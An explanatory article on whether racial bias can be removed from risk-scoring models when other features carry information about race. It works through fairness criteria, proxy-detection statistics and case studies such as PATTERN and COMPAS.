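# Removing race from a risk model when every feature carries it

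## What a risk model does and what would count as fixing it

A risk model is a rule that turns facts about a person into an estimated probability of some later event. Lenders use one to turn a payment history into a credit score, and landlords use the same scores to screen tenants. Employers use risk models to predict how productive an applicant will be or how long a new hire will stay. The dispute over race has been most heated in American criminal justice, according to Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. There the models estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial, and judges and parole boards use similar estimates later in a case. The facts that go into a model, such as an earlier conviction or the person's age, are called its features. Modellers set the weight of each feature using past cases with known outcomes, then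 apply those weights to new people.

The arithmetic can be simple. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for defendants awaiting trial, predicts missed hearings from four features. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists the point values in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A charge already pending at the time of arrest, any earlier conviction, and a missed hearing more than two years ago each add one point. One missed hearing within the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Someone with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing therefore has four of seven possible points, which a conversion table turns into a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

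Turning that 4 into a probability requires counting how often people who score a 4 miss court, and the rate can differ from place to place. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns new users that they will not know their own rates until they have used the tool for a while. To turn scores into decisions, the guide explains, local officials draw up a grid that matches a person's missed-court and new-arrest scores to a presumed level of release, from no extra conditions up to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. The judge may depart from the grid, which applies only to people the judge has already decided to release.

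People arguing about fairness usually reduce the model's score to a single cut-off, above which a person counts as high risk, because this lets them count mistakes. A defendant flagged as high risk who then appears in court is a false positive, and one rated low risk who then misses court is a false negative.

### Why designers leave race out

Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight tools commonly used in American policing, courts and parole, and none takes race as an input. One reason is that many designers and legal scholars assume the constitution forbids a government score that uses race openly, although no precedent had settled the point when Yang and Dobbie wrote. The researchers behind a tool for predicting violence by people with mental disorders dropped race so that nobody could mistake their work for racial profiling, and they reported only a trivial change in accuracy. Administrators in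 Allegheny County, which screens child-welfare calls with a risk model, left race out partly because it had added no significant accuracy. The PSA's makers stated in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography.

A race-blind model does not take race as an input during development or use, while a race-aware model uses a person's race when scoring that person. Making a model race-blind leaves its other features in place, and all eight tools in the survey use some measure of past crime, which differs by race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as another example, because where people live can reveal much of the same information as a race field.

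Such a feature is usually called a proxy, a word that has caused some confusion because people define it differently. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) describes a disagreement over whether criminal history is a proxy for race in which the two sides were using different definitions. On the narrow definition, a proxy has no predictive value of its own and only stands in for something else. On the broad one, any feature that correlates with race is a proxy. The broad definition is more useful to a modeller, since few features would meet the narrow one. In this broad sense, a proxy is any feature, or combination of features, from which someone could partly infer race.

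### One hundred invented defendants

Yang and Dobbie made up a small dataset to show what proxies do. It has 100 defendants, half Black and half white, with one feature (a prior criminal record) and one outcome (missing court).

| Group | People | Miss court | Share who miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a record | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| White, no record | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Black, with a record | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
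| Black, no record | 10 | 5 | 50% |

These counts are reconstructed from the coefficients Yang and Dobbie published. Their regression on the record alone has a constant of 0.111 and a weight of 0.707 for having a record, which fits 5 missed hearings among the 45 people without a record and 45 among the 55 people with one. When they add race, the constant becomes 0.038, the record's weight becomes 0.541 and being Black adds 0.330. The table reproduces those figures too. A slightly different table would give identical regressions, with five missed hearings moved from white defendants with a record to white defendants without one, and five moved the opposite way among Black defendants. Average scores and overall accuracy are the same for both tables, but the errors within each group differ.

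The numbers are invented and heavily exaggerated. Yang and Dobbie say the direction of the patterns largely mirrors real data, but the sizes are not estimates.

A group's base rate is the share of its members with the predicted event on record. Here it is 80 percent for Black defendants (40 of 50) and 20 percent for white defendants (10 of 50). The base rate doesn't show whether the record is accurate, which is disputed for outcomes such as arrest.

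If a modeller leaves race out and scores everyone on their record alone, people with a record get a predicted risk of 82 percent and people without one get 11 percent. Eight in ten Black defendants have a record, compared with three in ten white defendants, so the average score is 67.7 percent in the Black group and 32.3 percent in the white group. The difference between two groups' average predicted risk is called the score gap. Here it is 35.4 percentage points, even though the model has no information about race except what the record carries.

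### Four things people mean by a fix

Someone who wants this model fixed might want any of four things. One is that the model not use race. The record-only model already meets that demand, so if that is all they want, the model needs no further change.

A stricter demand is that the features should not stand in for race, as the record does in the example. The record gets a weight of 70.7 points when race is absent from the regression and 54.1 points when it is present. The surplus of 16.6 points is a proxy effect, the extra weight a feature gains by standing in for race when race is left out of the model. Yang and Dobbie call a model race-neutral only if it excludes both race and this surplus. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call both requirements anti-classification, but in practice the two can conflict. A modeller cannot tell how much of the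 record's weight is surplus without race data, so removing the surplus requires using race data while building the model.

Other critics care less about a model's inputs than its results, and want groups to get equal scores. This requirement, called demographic parity, means that scores or decisions are distributed alike in every group. Equal averages aren't enough, because two groups can have the same average score but different shares of people above the cut-off. With a cut-off at 50 percent, the record-only model fails badly, because it flags everyone with a record, which means 80 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) repeats a standard objection to demographic parity, that a court could achieve it between men and women by locking up women who pose no danger to anyone.

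The remaining demand is error-rate balance, which means that false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in every group. The false-positive rate is the share flagged among defendants who turn up for court, and the false-negative rate is the share not flagged among those who don't. In the example, the model flags five of the ten Black defendants who turn up, a false-positive rate of 50 percent, and five of the forty white defendants who turn up, a rate of 12.5 percent. The false-negative rate is 12.5 percent for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. The record-only model therefore meets the demand that race is not used but fails the other three.

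A model can also meet one standard while failing another. A court could flag the same share of each race by ranking defendants only against others of their own race, but this uses race openly. Equal error rates don't guarantee equality on other measures either, as Berk and colleagues show with invented parole figures for men and women. Both sexes have false-positive and false-negative rates of 40 percent, and the model predicts success for nearly the same share of each (50 percent of women, 47 percent of men). Yet a larger share of men than women fail on parole, so a prediction of success is wrong for 40 percent of the women who receive one and 57 percent of the men.

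In the parole figures, the same prediction means different things for different people. Calibration within groups rules this out for scores. It requires, for example, that among people of each race given a score of 30 percent, about 30 percent have the event. This is stronger than calibration overall, which *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines as the average outcome among everyone with a given score being equal to that score. The record-only model is calibrated overall, since 82 percent of the people with a score of 82 percent do miss court, but it is far from calibrated within groups. At a score of 82 percent, 67 percent of white defendants and 87.5 percent of Black defendants miss court. At a score of 11 percent, the rates are zero and 50 percent. On these numbers, leaving race out makes white defendants look riskier than they are and Black defendants look safer.

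The best-known public dispute about a risk model was over whether to compare its error rates across races or what its ratings mean for each race. COMPAS, a commercial tool, does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica examined its ratings in one county and found that, among defendants with no new arrest over two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of the Black defendants and 23.5 percent of the white defendants high risk. Northpointe, the company that owned the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race, roughly 60 percent. Mayson judges that both were right about the data but applied different standards. Northpointe's standard is closely related to calibration, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a well-calibrated score can still fail it at a particular cut-off.

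The PSA leaves out race and geography, as its makers promised. But when Policy Research Associates (2025) checked its missed-court score against local outcomes in Pennington County, they found that it predicted poorly and showed racial and gender bias. They recommended that the county stop using that score to set release conditions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel question whether the four demands are the right ones. They argue that insisting on blindness or equal errors can hurt the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration alone does little to ensure equitable decisions. They would usually prefer to treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available, and they accept that this will often mean using race. In the example, adding race to the regression makes the average scores match the base rates but widens the score gap from 35 points to 60. Readers who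 think the gap is the injustice will therefore want the opposite repair from those who think inaccurate scores are, and no useful model can satisfy everyone while base rates differ.

### Keeping track of accuracy

A model that gives everybody a score of 50 percent meets all four demands. It uses neither race nor any proxy, the scores are identical, and the error rates are equal because any cut-off flags either everyone or no one. But it isn't useful, because its scores give a judge no information about anyone's risk. Comparing repairs therefore requires measuring how much predictive value each one removes.

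The Brier score is a convenient one. It is the average squared error of the predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of people, pᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person misses court and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better, and zero is perfect. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A defendant with a predicted probability of 82 percent adds 0.03 to the total if they miss court and 0.67 if they appear.

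In the sum for the record-only model, the 45 people with a record who miss court together contribute 1.5, and the 10 with a record who turn up contribute 6.7. Among those without a record, the 5 who miss court contribute 4.0 and the 40 who turn up contribute 0.5. The total is about 12.6, and dividing by 100 people gives a Brier score of 0.126. Predicting 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25, so using the record removes roughly half of the error. Adding race to Yang and Dobbie's regression lowers the score further, to 0.106.

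The Brier score is an average over all defendants, so it can hide differences in error between groups. The record-only model scores 0.08 for white defendants and 0.17 for Black defendants, and a repair could shift error from one group to the other while barely changing the overall score.

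## Measuring how much race each feature carries

Before changing a model's features, a modeller needs to know how much they reveal about race. This requires a dataset that includes each person's race alongside the features. The modeller measures how well each feature predicts race on its own, then how well all of them predict it together. Neither test uses the outcome, such as missing court, so the tests can show that a feature carries a lot of information about race whether or not it predicts risk.

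### One feature at a time

The simplest measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when a feature and race have no straight-line relationship. Among the 100 invented defendants, the correlation between having a record and being Black is 0.50. Its square, 25 percent, is the share of the variation in race that the record accounts for. Someone who guessed that everyone with a record was Black and everyone else was white would be correct for 75 of the 100 defendants, compared with about 50 by tossing a coin.

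Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. If most of the Black defendants were in their thirties and the white defendants were either younger or older, age would reveal a lot about race while its correlation with race stayed near zero. Mutual information covers such cases. It measures how much uncertainty about race disappears when someone learns the value of a feature:

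I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about race Z, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after looking at feature X. With equal numbers of Black and white defendants, H(Z) is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. Learning whether a defendant has a record lowers the average uncertainty to 0.81 bits, so the record carries 0.19 bits of information about race.

### All the features together

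A risk model combines its features, so testing them one at a time can miss much of the information about race that the model could use. Suppose half the defendants of each race rent their homes, and half of each race live east of a river. Neither fact alone helps predict a defendant's race. But if every Black defendant either rents in the east or owns in the west, and every white defendant either owns in the east or rents in the west, the two facts together reveal every defendant's race.

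To run the joint test, a modeller trains a second model to predict race from all the features and tests it on people who weren't in the training data. The second model should be at least as flexible as the risk model. In the housing example, a linear regression that adds up the two facts would do no better than chance, while a model that used combinations of them could predict every defendant's race correctly. The joint result matters more than the single-feature results because it comes closer to what the risk model could reconstruct.

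Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, looked for combined proxies inside a fitted model. A linear model's prediction is a sum of terms, each a feature multiplied by its weight. They call any part of that sum a component, including a part that uses only a fraction of some terms. A component P is a proxy for race if it reaches a chosen threshold on both of these measures:

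Association(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

Influence(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between the component and race. Influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the prediction, Ŷ. Requiring both to be high rules out a component that tracks race closely but barely affects the prediction, or one that strongly affects the prediction but has little to do with race. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 means a correlation of about 0.22.

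One test of this method used a deliberately naive model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. The model used the 90 features left after removing those that measured race directly. The strongest single feature had an association of 0.73 with the racial makeup of a community. A component built from 58 of the 90 features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Race was also more strongly associated with the predicted crime rates (0.65) than with the actual rates in the training data (0.48). Declaring any one feature acceptable made little difference, because the others still formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

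Those figures describe communities, and averages for whole towns usually correlate more strongly than data on individuals. The same method found much weaker proxies in individual data. The Chicago police used a model called the Strategic Subject List to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues approximated it with a linear regression on its eight inputs, using records for 290,085 people. Components with an association of 0.04 had an influence of only about 0.04, and at an association of 0.07 the influence fell to zero. Much of the proxy use they found came from one input, gang membership.

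### Significance and strength

Yang and Dobbie tested features individually and jointly for correlation with race, using 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men released before trial. They didn't have the exact inputs of the Public Safety Assessment, so they used eleven similar features, including age, earlier convictions, missed hearings, the type of charge and average income in the county of arrest. They report that every feature was significantly correlated with race and conclude that real data probably contain no uncorrelated features.

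A statistically significant correlation is one that chance would be unlikely to produce. In a sample this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant. About 10 percent of the white men's cases and 9 percent of the Black men's involved a property charge. With this many cases, chance would typically shift that gap by only about 0.13 percentage points, so a one-point gap stands out. In a sample of 1,000 cases with the same racial mix, chance would typically shift it by about two points, so a one-point gap would be indistinguishable from no gap. Yet a property charge is an equally weak indicator of race in both samples.

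One way to measure how much race a feature carries is to see how far it changes a guess about a man's race. Black men account for 76 percent of the New York cases and about 74 percent of those with a property charge, so learning of a property charge barely changes the guess. A drunk-driving charge changes it more. It appears in 12 percent of the white men's cases and 4 percent of the Black men's, so only about half of the men facing one are Black.

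No feature tested alone accounts for more than 2.1 percent of the variation in race. All eleven together account for 8.5 percent, far less than the 25 percent that one feature explains in the invented data. The proxy effects are also small. When Yang and Dobbie left race out of their model, the weight on a drunk-driving charge went from −6.4 to −7.2 percentage points, the largest change for any feature. A more flexible method than linear regression might recover more about race from the same features. Still, the New York features can all be correlated with race and, even together, fall far short of replacing a race field.

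### Features that give away a small group

Correlation and mutual information are averages over everybody, so a feature that reveals a lot about only a few people can have a low value on both. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test meant to catch such features. The modeller splits a feature into regions, such as tenths of the population by income or countries of birth, and calculates the share of people in each region who belong to a given racial group. The feature's score is the highest of these shares, and the feature counts as a proxy if its score reaches a threshold, T.

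A single threshold for all groups would be much harder to reach for small groups than for large ones. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence instead, using a Bayes factor, B. This is the number of times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If the group makes up a share π of the population, the threshold is:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The table compares a fixed threshold of 95 percent with one that requires a Bayes factor of 19 for every group.

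| Group's share of population | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | Threshold T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

If a group makes up 3 percent of the population, living in a region where 37 percent of people belong to it is strong evidence of membership, because members are about twelve times as common there as in the whole population. If a group makes up 80 percent of the population, living in a region where even 95 percent of people belong to it adds fairly little to what the group's overall share already suggests.

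Sharma tried the test on Adult, a widely used dataset of American census records. Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3.1 percent of it, which puts their threshold at 38 percent. Nine countries of birth exceeded that threshold, including the Philippines. Of the 295 people born in the Philippines, 95 percent belonged to the group. Being born in the United States scored higher on mutual information than being born in any of the nine, although only 1 percent of people born in the United States belonged to the group. No value of any feature passed the 99.1 percent threshold for white people.

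The result depends heavily on the choice of B. In the invented data, 73 percent of defendants with a record are Black and 78 percent of those without one are white. If B is 3, the threshold for both groups is 75 percent, so the record counts as a proxy for being white but not for being Black. If B is 19, it counts as neither. With so few people, a careful modeller would also allow for sampling error, as Sharma recommends. Sharma leaves B to the user and suggests being guided by features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores. A lender that sets B this way could end up approving the features it already uses.

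Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an online lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on methods in the paper. The paper also describes a way to adjust flagged features instead of dropping them. According to the paper, several features can each stay below T and still reveal race together, and such combinations may be critical for predicting creditworthiness. The test improves on other single-feature measures, but a modeller would still need to run the joint test.

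### When nobody recorded race

All these tests need to know people's race, and American lending law restricts collecting it. Lenders and researchers often estimate it from surnames and addresses instead. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, describe the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two sets of census figures:

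P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose a neighbourhood is 30 percent Black and 70 percent white, and 0.6 percent of Black Americans and 0.2 percent of white Americans have a certain surname. Multiplying each group's share of the neighbourhood by its rate of the surname gives 0.18 percent for Black residents and 0.14 percent for white residents. The method therefore gives a resident with that name a 56 percent chance of being Black, which is 0.18 divided by the total of 0.32.

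The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That isn't always true, because people often live near others with similar backgrounds. The census also undercounts minority groups, and its surname list leaves out names that fewer than 100 people have.

Errors in these estimates can hide the gap an auditor is looking for. The usual approach counts the resident in the example as 56 percent of a Black applicant and 44 percent of a white one. If lenders approve Black applicants less often than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, this weighting makes the two groups' approval rates look closer than they are.

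Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues compared estimated approval rates with true ones in about 1.5 million mortgage records from five eastern states. The records contained no names, so the standard method could use only location, which made this a harder test than usual. Its estimates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers got much closer to the true rates by training a model to predict race from those estimates, income, loan size and the lender's decision. Training it required the recorded race of some applicants, which many lenders don't have.

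Estimated race also makes proxies look weaker. In an example from Sharma, the estimates give every true member of a group a 90 percent chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10 percent chance. A region with 95 percent members then appears to have only 86 percent members, which falls short of a 95 percent threshold. An auditor who knows how accurate the estimates are can lower the threshold to 86 percent. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested, so it fails for postcodes when the race estimates come from addresses.

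### Race in medical scans

Sometimes there is no identifiable feature to test. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors generally cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

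The researchers could not find what the models were using to predict race. Body-mass index predicted race barely better than chance, at 0.55, and breast density reached only 0.61. The models could still predict race from images filtered or degraded so heavily that people could not make out the anatomy. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about race, so testing the inputs one by one would suggest that the scans contained no information about it. Detecting that information requires testing the inputs together, and even that doesn't show the modeller what to remove.

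### Whether race can be separated from its proxies

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that many so-called proxies are part of what race has meant, because officials used them to decide which race people were. Nineteenth-century American courts looked at hair texture and the shape of people's noses. Census takers late in that century classified some people of mixed Native American and white descent by where they lived, counting those who lived among white people as white. If an address helped determine someone's race, the article argues, it makes little sense to separate the address into a racial part and a neutral remainder. Measuring how much race a feature carries, however, seems to assume that race and the feature are separate things.

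The objection is to removing race from features, and it is weaker against an audit. The article itself allows the use of race categories that people choose for themselves or that institutions assign. Whatever race ultimately is, an auditor with a column of such labels can use ordinary statistics to measure how well the other columns predict it. If officials once used addresses to assign the labels, the audit should find that addresses predict them well.

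The audit's result still depends on the race labels. A court that records a police officer's impression of a defendant's race may get a different result from one that asks the defendant. The audit also can't determine how strong an association must be to make a feature unacceptable. According to the article, that is a moral and political decision, which programmers often make without explaining it. A modeller who then removes everything in a feature that the labels predict can claim to have broken its statistical link with those labels, but can't call what remains race-free without taking a view on what race is.

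## Dropping the features most correlated with race

The simplest repair is to remove the features that an audit has shown to carry the most information about race, then refit the model on the rest.

### Why people favour it

Dropping features is appealing partly because anyone can check that it was done. A defence lawyer doesn't need statistics to confirm that a tool no longer uses information about employment. A court also doesn't need racial data to score someone, and a modeller who chooses which features to drop by judgement, without an audit, doesn't need it either.

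Advocates also argue that nobody should lose their liberty for being poor or living in the wrong place, even if those facts predict rearrest. This argument doesn't depend on whether dropping a feature such as address narrows the score gap. The American Civil Liberties Union objected on similar grounds to the federal prison system's risk tool, in a statement published in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022). It called using biased data as inputs a policy choice with dangerous ramifications, and blamed the bias on under-investment in marginalized communities and over-policing there.

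Several well-known tools reflect this view. The Salient Factor Score, which federal parole officials used to estimate the risk of releasing a prisoner, at first counted schooling and employment but later dropped both. Virginia's sentencing instrument dropped employment. The Public Safety Assessment doesn't use schooling, employment, or where a defendant lives. But all three kept criminal history, which is usually among the strongest predictors of rearrest and also differs by race.

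Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission removed past arrests from its planned tool and relied on convictions instead, although this made the model less accurate. The commission did this because arrests predicted so differently for different races. That is a separate problem from correlation with race, since a feature can be far more common in one group and still predict the same thing for everyone who has it.

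### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

PATTERN is the best-documented case of dropping features to narrow racial gaps. The federal Bureau of Prisons uses it to score prisoners' risk of being rearrested or returned to prison within three years of release. The scores affect how soon people get out. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those who stay in the minimum- or low-risk categories earn 5 more.

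The government announced the tool in July 2019, and critics warned that it could perpetuate racial disparities in the justice system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) reports that the department responded by dropping two items, a person's age at first arrest or conviction and whether they had surrendered voluntarily. The department estimated that this reduced predictive accuracy by about one percent, which it considered acceptable if the change prevented actual or perceived bias.

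Critics also wanted the department to stop counting violations of supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison, because they expected these to weigh more heavily on Black and Hispanic people. The department found that 7.3 percent of Black people released between 2009 and 2015 had such a violation as their only reoffence, compared with 7.9 percent of white people. It concluded that removing the violations would probably widen the disparity, so it kept them. These violations were part of the outcome PATTERN predicts, not a feature, but a modeller who drops features by reputation could also be wrong about the effect on disparity.

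The department called the tool neutral because its AUC was nearly equal across races. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Each racial group's AUC is calculated from pairs within that group, so adding ten points to every score in the group leaves its AUC unchanged. Equal AUCs therefore can't show whether a tool rates a whole group too high.

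Later reviews compared people of different races who had the same score and found that PATTERN rated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people too high relative to white people. Reviewers also found errors in how the department had built the tool, and a corrected version replaced it in April 2022. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the correction neither worsened nor solved the racial bias.

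That review covered 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, a larger difference than in earlier reviews. For Black women the difference was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 among people released a year earlier. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so the tool rated their risk too low. But on PATTERN's separate score for violent reoffending, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence.

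None of this isolates the effect of the two dropped items, and the problem might have been worse with them. But the published scoring guide shows how much of the racial gap in scores comes from items the department kept. Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general scale and white men 29.8, a gap of 13 points. Multiplying the points for each answer by the share of men who gave it shows that criminal history accounts for 6.6 of those points and current age for 4.1. Education, which other tools dropped on principle, accounts for about 0.2. A man with the longest criminal history gets 40 points for that item, enough to put him in the medium-risk category before the tool counts any other item.

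### Choosing what to drop

In a model that adds up points, a feature's contribution to the score gap depends on two things:

Contribution to gap = weight × (average among Black people − average among white people)

A feature can differ greatly by race but add little to the gap because its weight is small, as education does in PATTERN. Ranking features by their correlation with race therefore isn't enough to decide which to drop. A modeller should also measure how much each feature adds to the gap and to accuracy, and drop those that add a lot to the first and little to the second.

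Jabri (2018), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, made this comparison for COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. The data covered 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri estimated what went into the scores by regressing them on each man's age, charge and record, along with five facts about his neighbourhood, including its poverty rate and share of Black residents. Living in an area with a poverty rate 14 percentage points higher counted for about as much as one more prior offence.

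The table compares neighbourhood with the number of prior offences. The middle column comes from Jabri's own models of rearrest and uses a measure of fit that was 0.097 with every feature included. The last column refers to the COMPAS scores, and its entry for prior offences is calculated from Jabri's published weights and averages.

| Feature | Fit lost by dropping it | Share of the Black–white score gap |
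|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 0.003 | 21% |
| Prior offences | 0.043 | 29% |

Neighbourhood is the obvious feature to drop. It accounts for a fifth of the gap but adds almost nothing to the predictions, and in a second version of the test it added nothing. Prior offences account for somewhat more of the gap, but dropping them would remove nearly half of the model's fit.

Jabri then subtracted neighbourhood's estimated share from the scores of men who weren't used in the estimate, and flagged about as many of them as before. The share of correct predictions fell only slightly, from 62.8 to 62.5 percent, or about seven men in a test group of fewer than 2,400. But some of the mistakes shifted from Black men to white men. Among men who were not rearrested, the share wrongly flagged fell from 50.7 to 47.5 percent for Black men and rose from 21.9 to 27.1 percent for white men.

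These figures depend on a guess about the formula. COMPAS also asks about things such as friends' criminal records, which Jabri couldn't observe and which probably vary by neighbourhood. Some of the weight the regression gives to neighbourhood may therefore reflect these other factors.

### The remaining features take over

When a modeller drops a feature and refits a linear model, the weights on the other features change. With one feature dropped and one kept, the change is:

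New weight = old weight + (dropped feature's weight × d)

Here d is how much the dropped feature rises, on average, when the kept feature rises by one unit. If the two are unrelated, d is zero and the kept feature's weight doesn't change. If they usually occur together, the kept feature's weight absorbs part of the dropped feature's effect. The record gets its proxy effect in the same way in the invented data, where the dropped feature is race itself.

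In Jabri's regressions on the COMPAS scores, leaving out prior offences raised the weight on the share of Black residents in a man's neighbourhood from 0.12 to 0.30, and the weight on each juvenile felony from about 0.10 to 0.25. Without age, the weight on the share of Black residents rose to 0.39. A modeller who dropped prior offences to reduce racial disparity could end up with a model that relied more on the racial makeup of people's neighbourhoods.

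The effect is much smaller when neighbourhood is dropped. The weight on each prior offence rises only from 0.092 to 0.099. Since Black men in the data average about two more priors than white men, this would restore about a tenth of the gap that neighbourhood had added. Jabri's test of the scores omits this increase because it subtracts neighbourhood's contribution and keeps the other weights fixed. A refitted model would therefore probably narrow the gap a little less than the test suggests.

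### When every feature is correlated with race

A modeller could try to stop other features from standing in for race by dropping those features too. In the New York data, Yang and Dobbie found that every feature was significantly correlated with race, so a strict rule against correlated features would leave the model with no features.

In the example of the 100 invented defendants, the only feature is a criminal record. Without it, the best the model can do is assign everyone the overall rate of missing court.

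| | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Black defendants | 67.7% | 50% |
| Average score, white defendants | 32.3% | 50% |
| Score gap | 35.4 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.25 |

The gap disappears, but the model loses all its predictive information. Each group's average score is now 30 points from its base rate, up from about 12. The change most hurts the 40 defendants who have no record and turn up for court, five of whom are Black. Their predicted risk rises from 11 percent to 50 percent.

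Real models have more features, so the choice is rarely this stark. But Mayson expects a similar tradeoff with criminal history. Dropping it might greatly narrow the racial gap in predicted arrests but badly damage the model's ability to predict them. Some critics would welcome a weaker model if it predicts something as dubious as arrest for any offence. Mayson answers that courts should then stop predicting such arrests rather than keep a tool that predicts them badly. Dropping a feature makes more sense if the feature predicts who gets caught rather than who offends, but showing that requires evidence about how police record crime.

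### Harm to the people it should help

Even dropping only race, usually the first feature designers remove, can make scores less fair to Black defendants. Mayson gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, she writes, so three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city. They hardly ever arrested white men, so three arrests were a bad sign in a white man's record, but a model without race gives both men the same score.

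Suppose 100 men have three past arrests each, and 80 of them are Black and 20 are white. If 30 percent of the Black men and 60 percent of the white men go on to commit a serious crime, that is 24 Black men and 12 white men, so a race-blind model gives all 100 men a risk of 36 percent. That is 6 points too high for the Black men and 24 points too low for the white men. Using race would lower the Black men's scores and make the model more accurate.

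Mayson's account is an anecdote, but she cites developers who similarly found in data that past misdemeanour convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of colour. The usual response is to drop the feature. This stops arrests from distorting the model's predictions, but it also discards the useful information in them, and Mayson warns that the extra errors may fall mostly on Black communities. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the bank UniCredit, recommend training first on all the available data so that the model doesn't miss patterns among minorities. Medical researchers have a related dispute over models that leave out race.

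The New Orleans pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the invented data, a record predicts a higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones, so a model that leaves out race underestimates the risk of Black defendants with a record. PATTERN overestimates Black men's risk of reoffending in general but underestimates their risk of violent reoffending. A modeller has to check outcomes by race to tell whether excluding a variable will make the model overestimate or underestimate a group's risk.

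A small gap between racial groups' average scores does not show that excluding features has worked. In the National Institute of Justice review, Black and white women had almost identical average scores on PATTERN's general scale, 20.5 and 20.3. Yet 26.6 percent of the Black women reoffended within three years, compared with 34.2 percent of the white women, so the similar scores made the Black women look riskier than they were.

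### When a person makes the final decision

Judges can see a defendant's race even if the model can't use it. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, studied what happens when a decision-maker overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose a judge believes that Black defendants are 30 points riskier than otherwise similar white defendants, when the true difference is 10 points. The judge can learn from a score that combines both groups that defendants in general are safer than expected. The judge then lowers both estimates equally, and the 30-point difference remains.

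Separate scores for each group give the judge a reason to change that belief. In the simplest version of the model, with groups of equal size, the difference in the judge's estimates becomes on average:

w × believed difference + (1 − w) × true difference, where w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²/2)

Here σ² is the random variation in individual outcomes, τ² is how unsure the judge was initially, and n is the number of past cases the score is based on. If w is one half, the judge's estimate of the difference falls from 30 points to 20. As n grows, w shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the true difference of 10 points. Hiding group membership would leave the judge's decisions more unequal and less accurate.

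The proofs concern group membership itself. Gillis and colleagues say, without proving it, that the result carries over to close proxies, because scores that leave out those proxies reveal less about true differences between groups. They also assume that the past data are accurate and that the judge is willing to learn from them. A better score won't correct a judge who is certain of the 30 points or who dislikes one group.

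An online experiment tested the idea with gender. 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a short maths test after seeing the average score of similar test-takers. Women had done better than men, but when the averages combined men and women, participants guessed on average that men had done better. When the averages were separate, the guesses for men and women no longer differed. However, the preliminary analysis traced the mistake to a misunderstanding of how education related to maths scores, not to a belief that women did worse than similar men. Participants who saw men and women of matching age and education guessed about the same scores for both with the combined averages, and higher scores for women with the separate averages.

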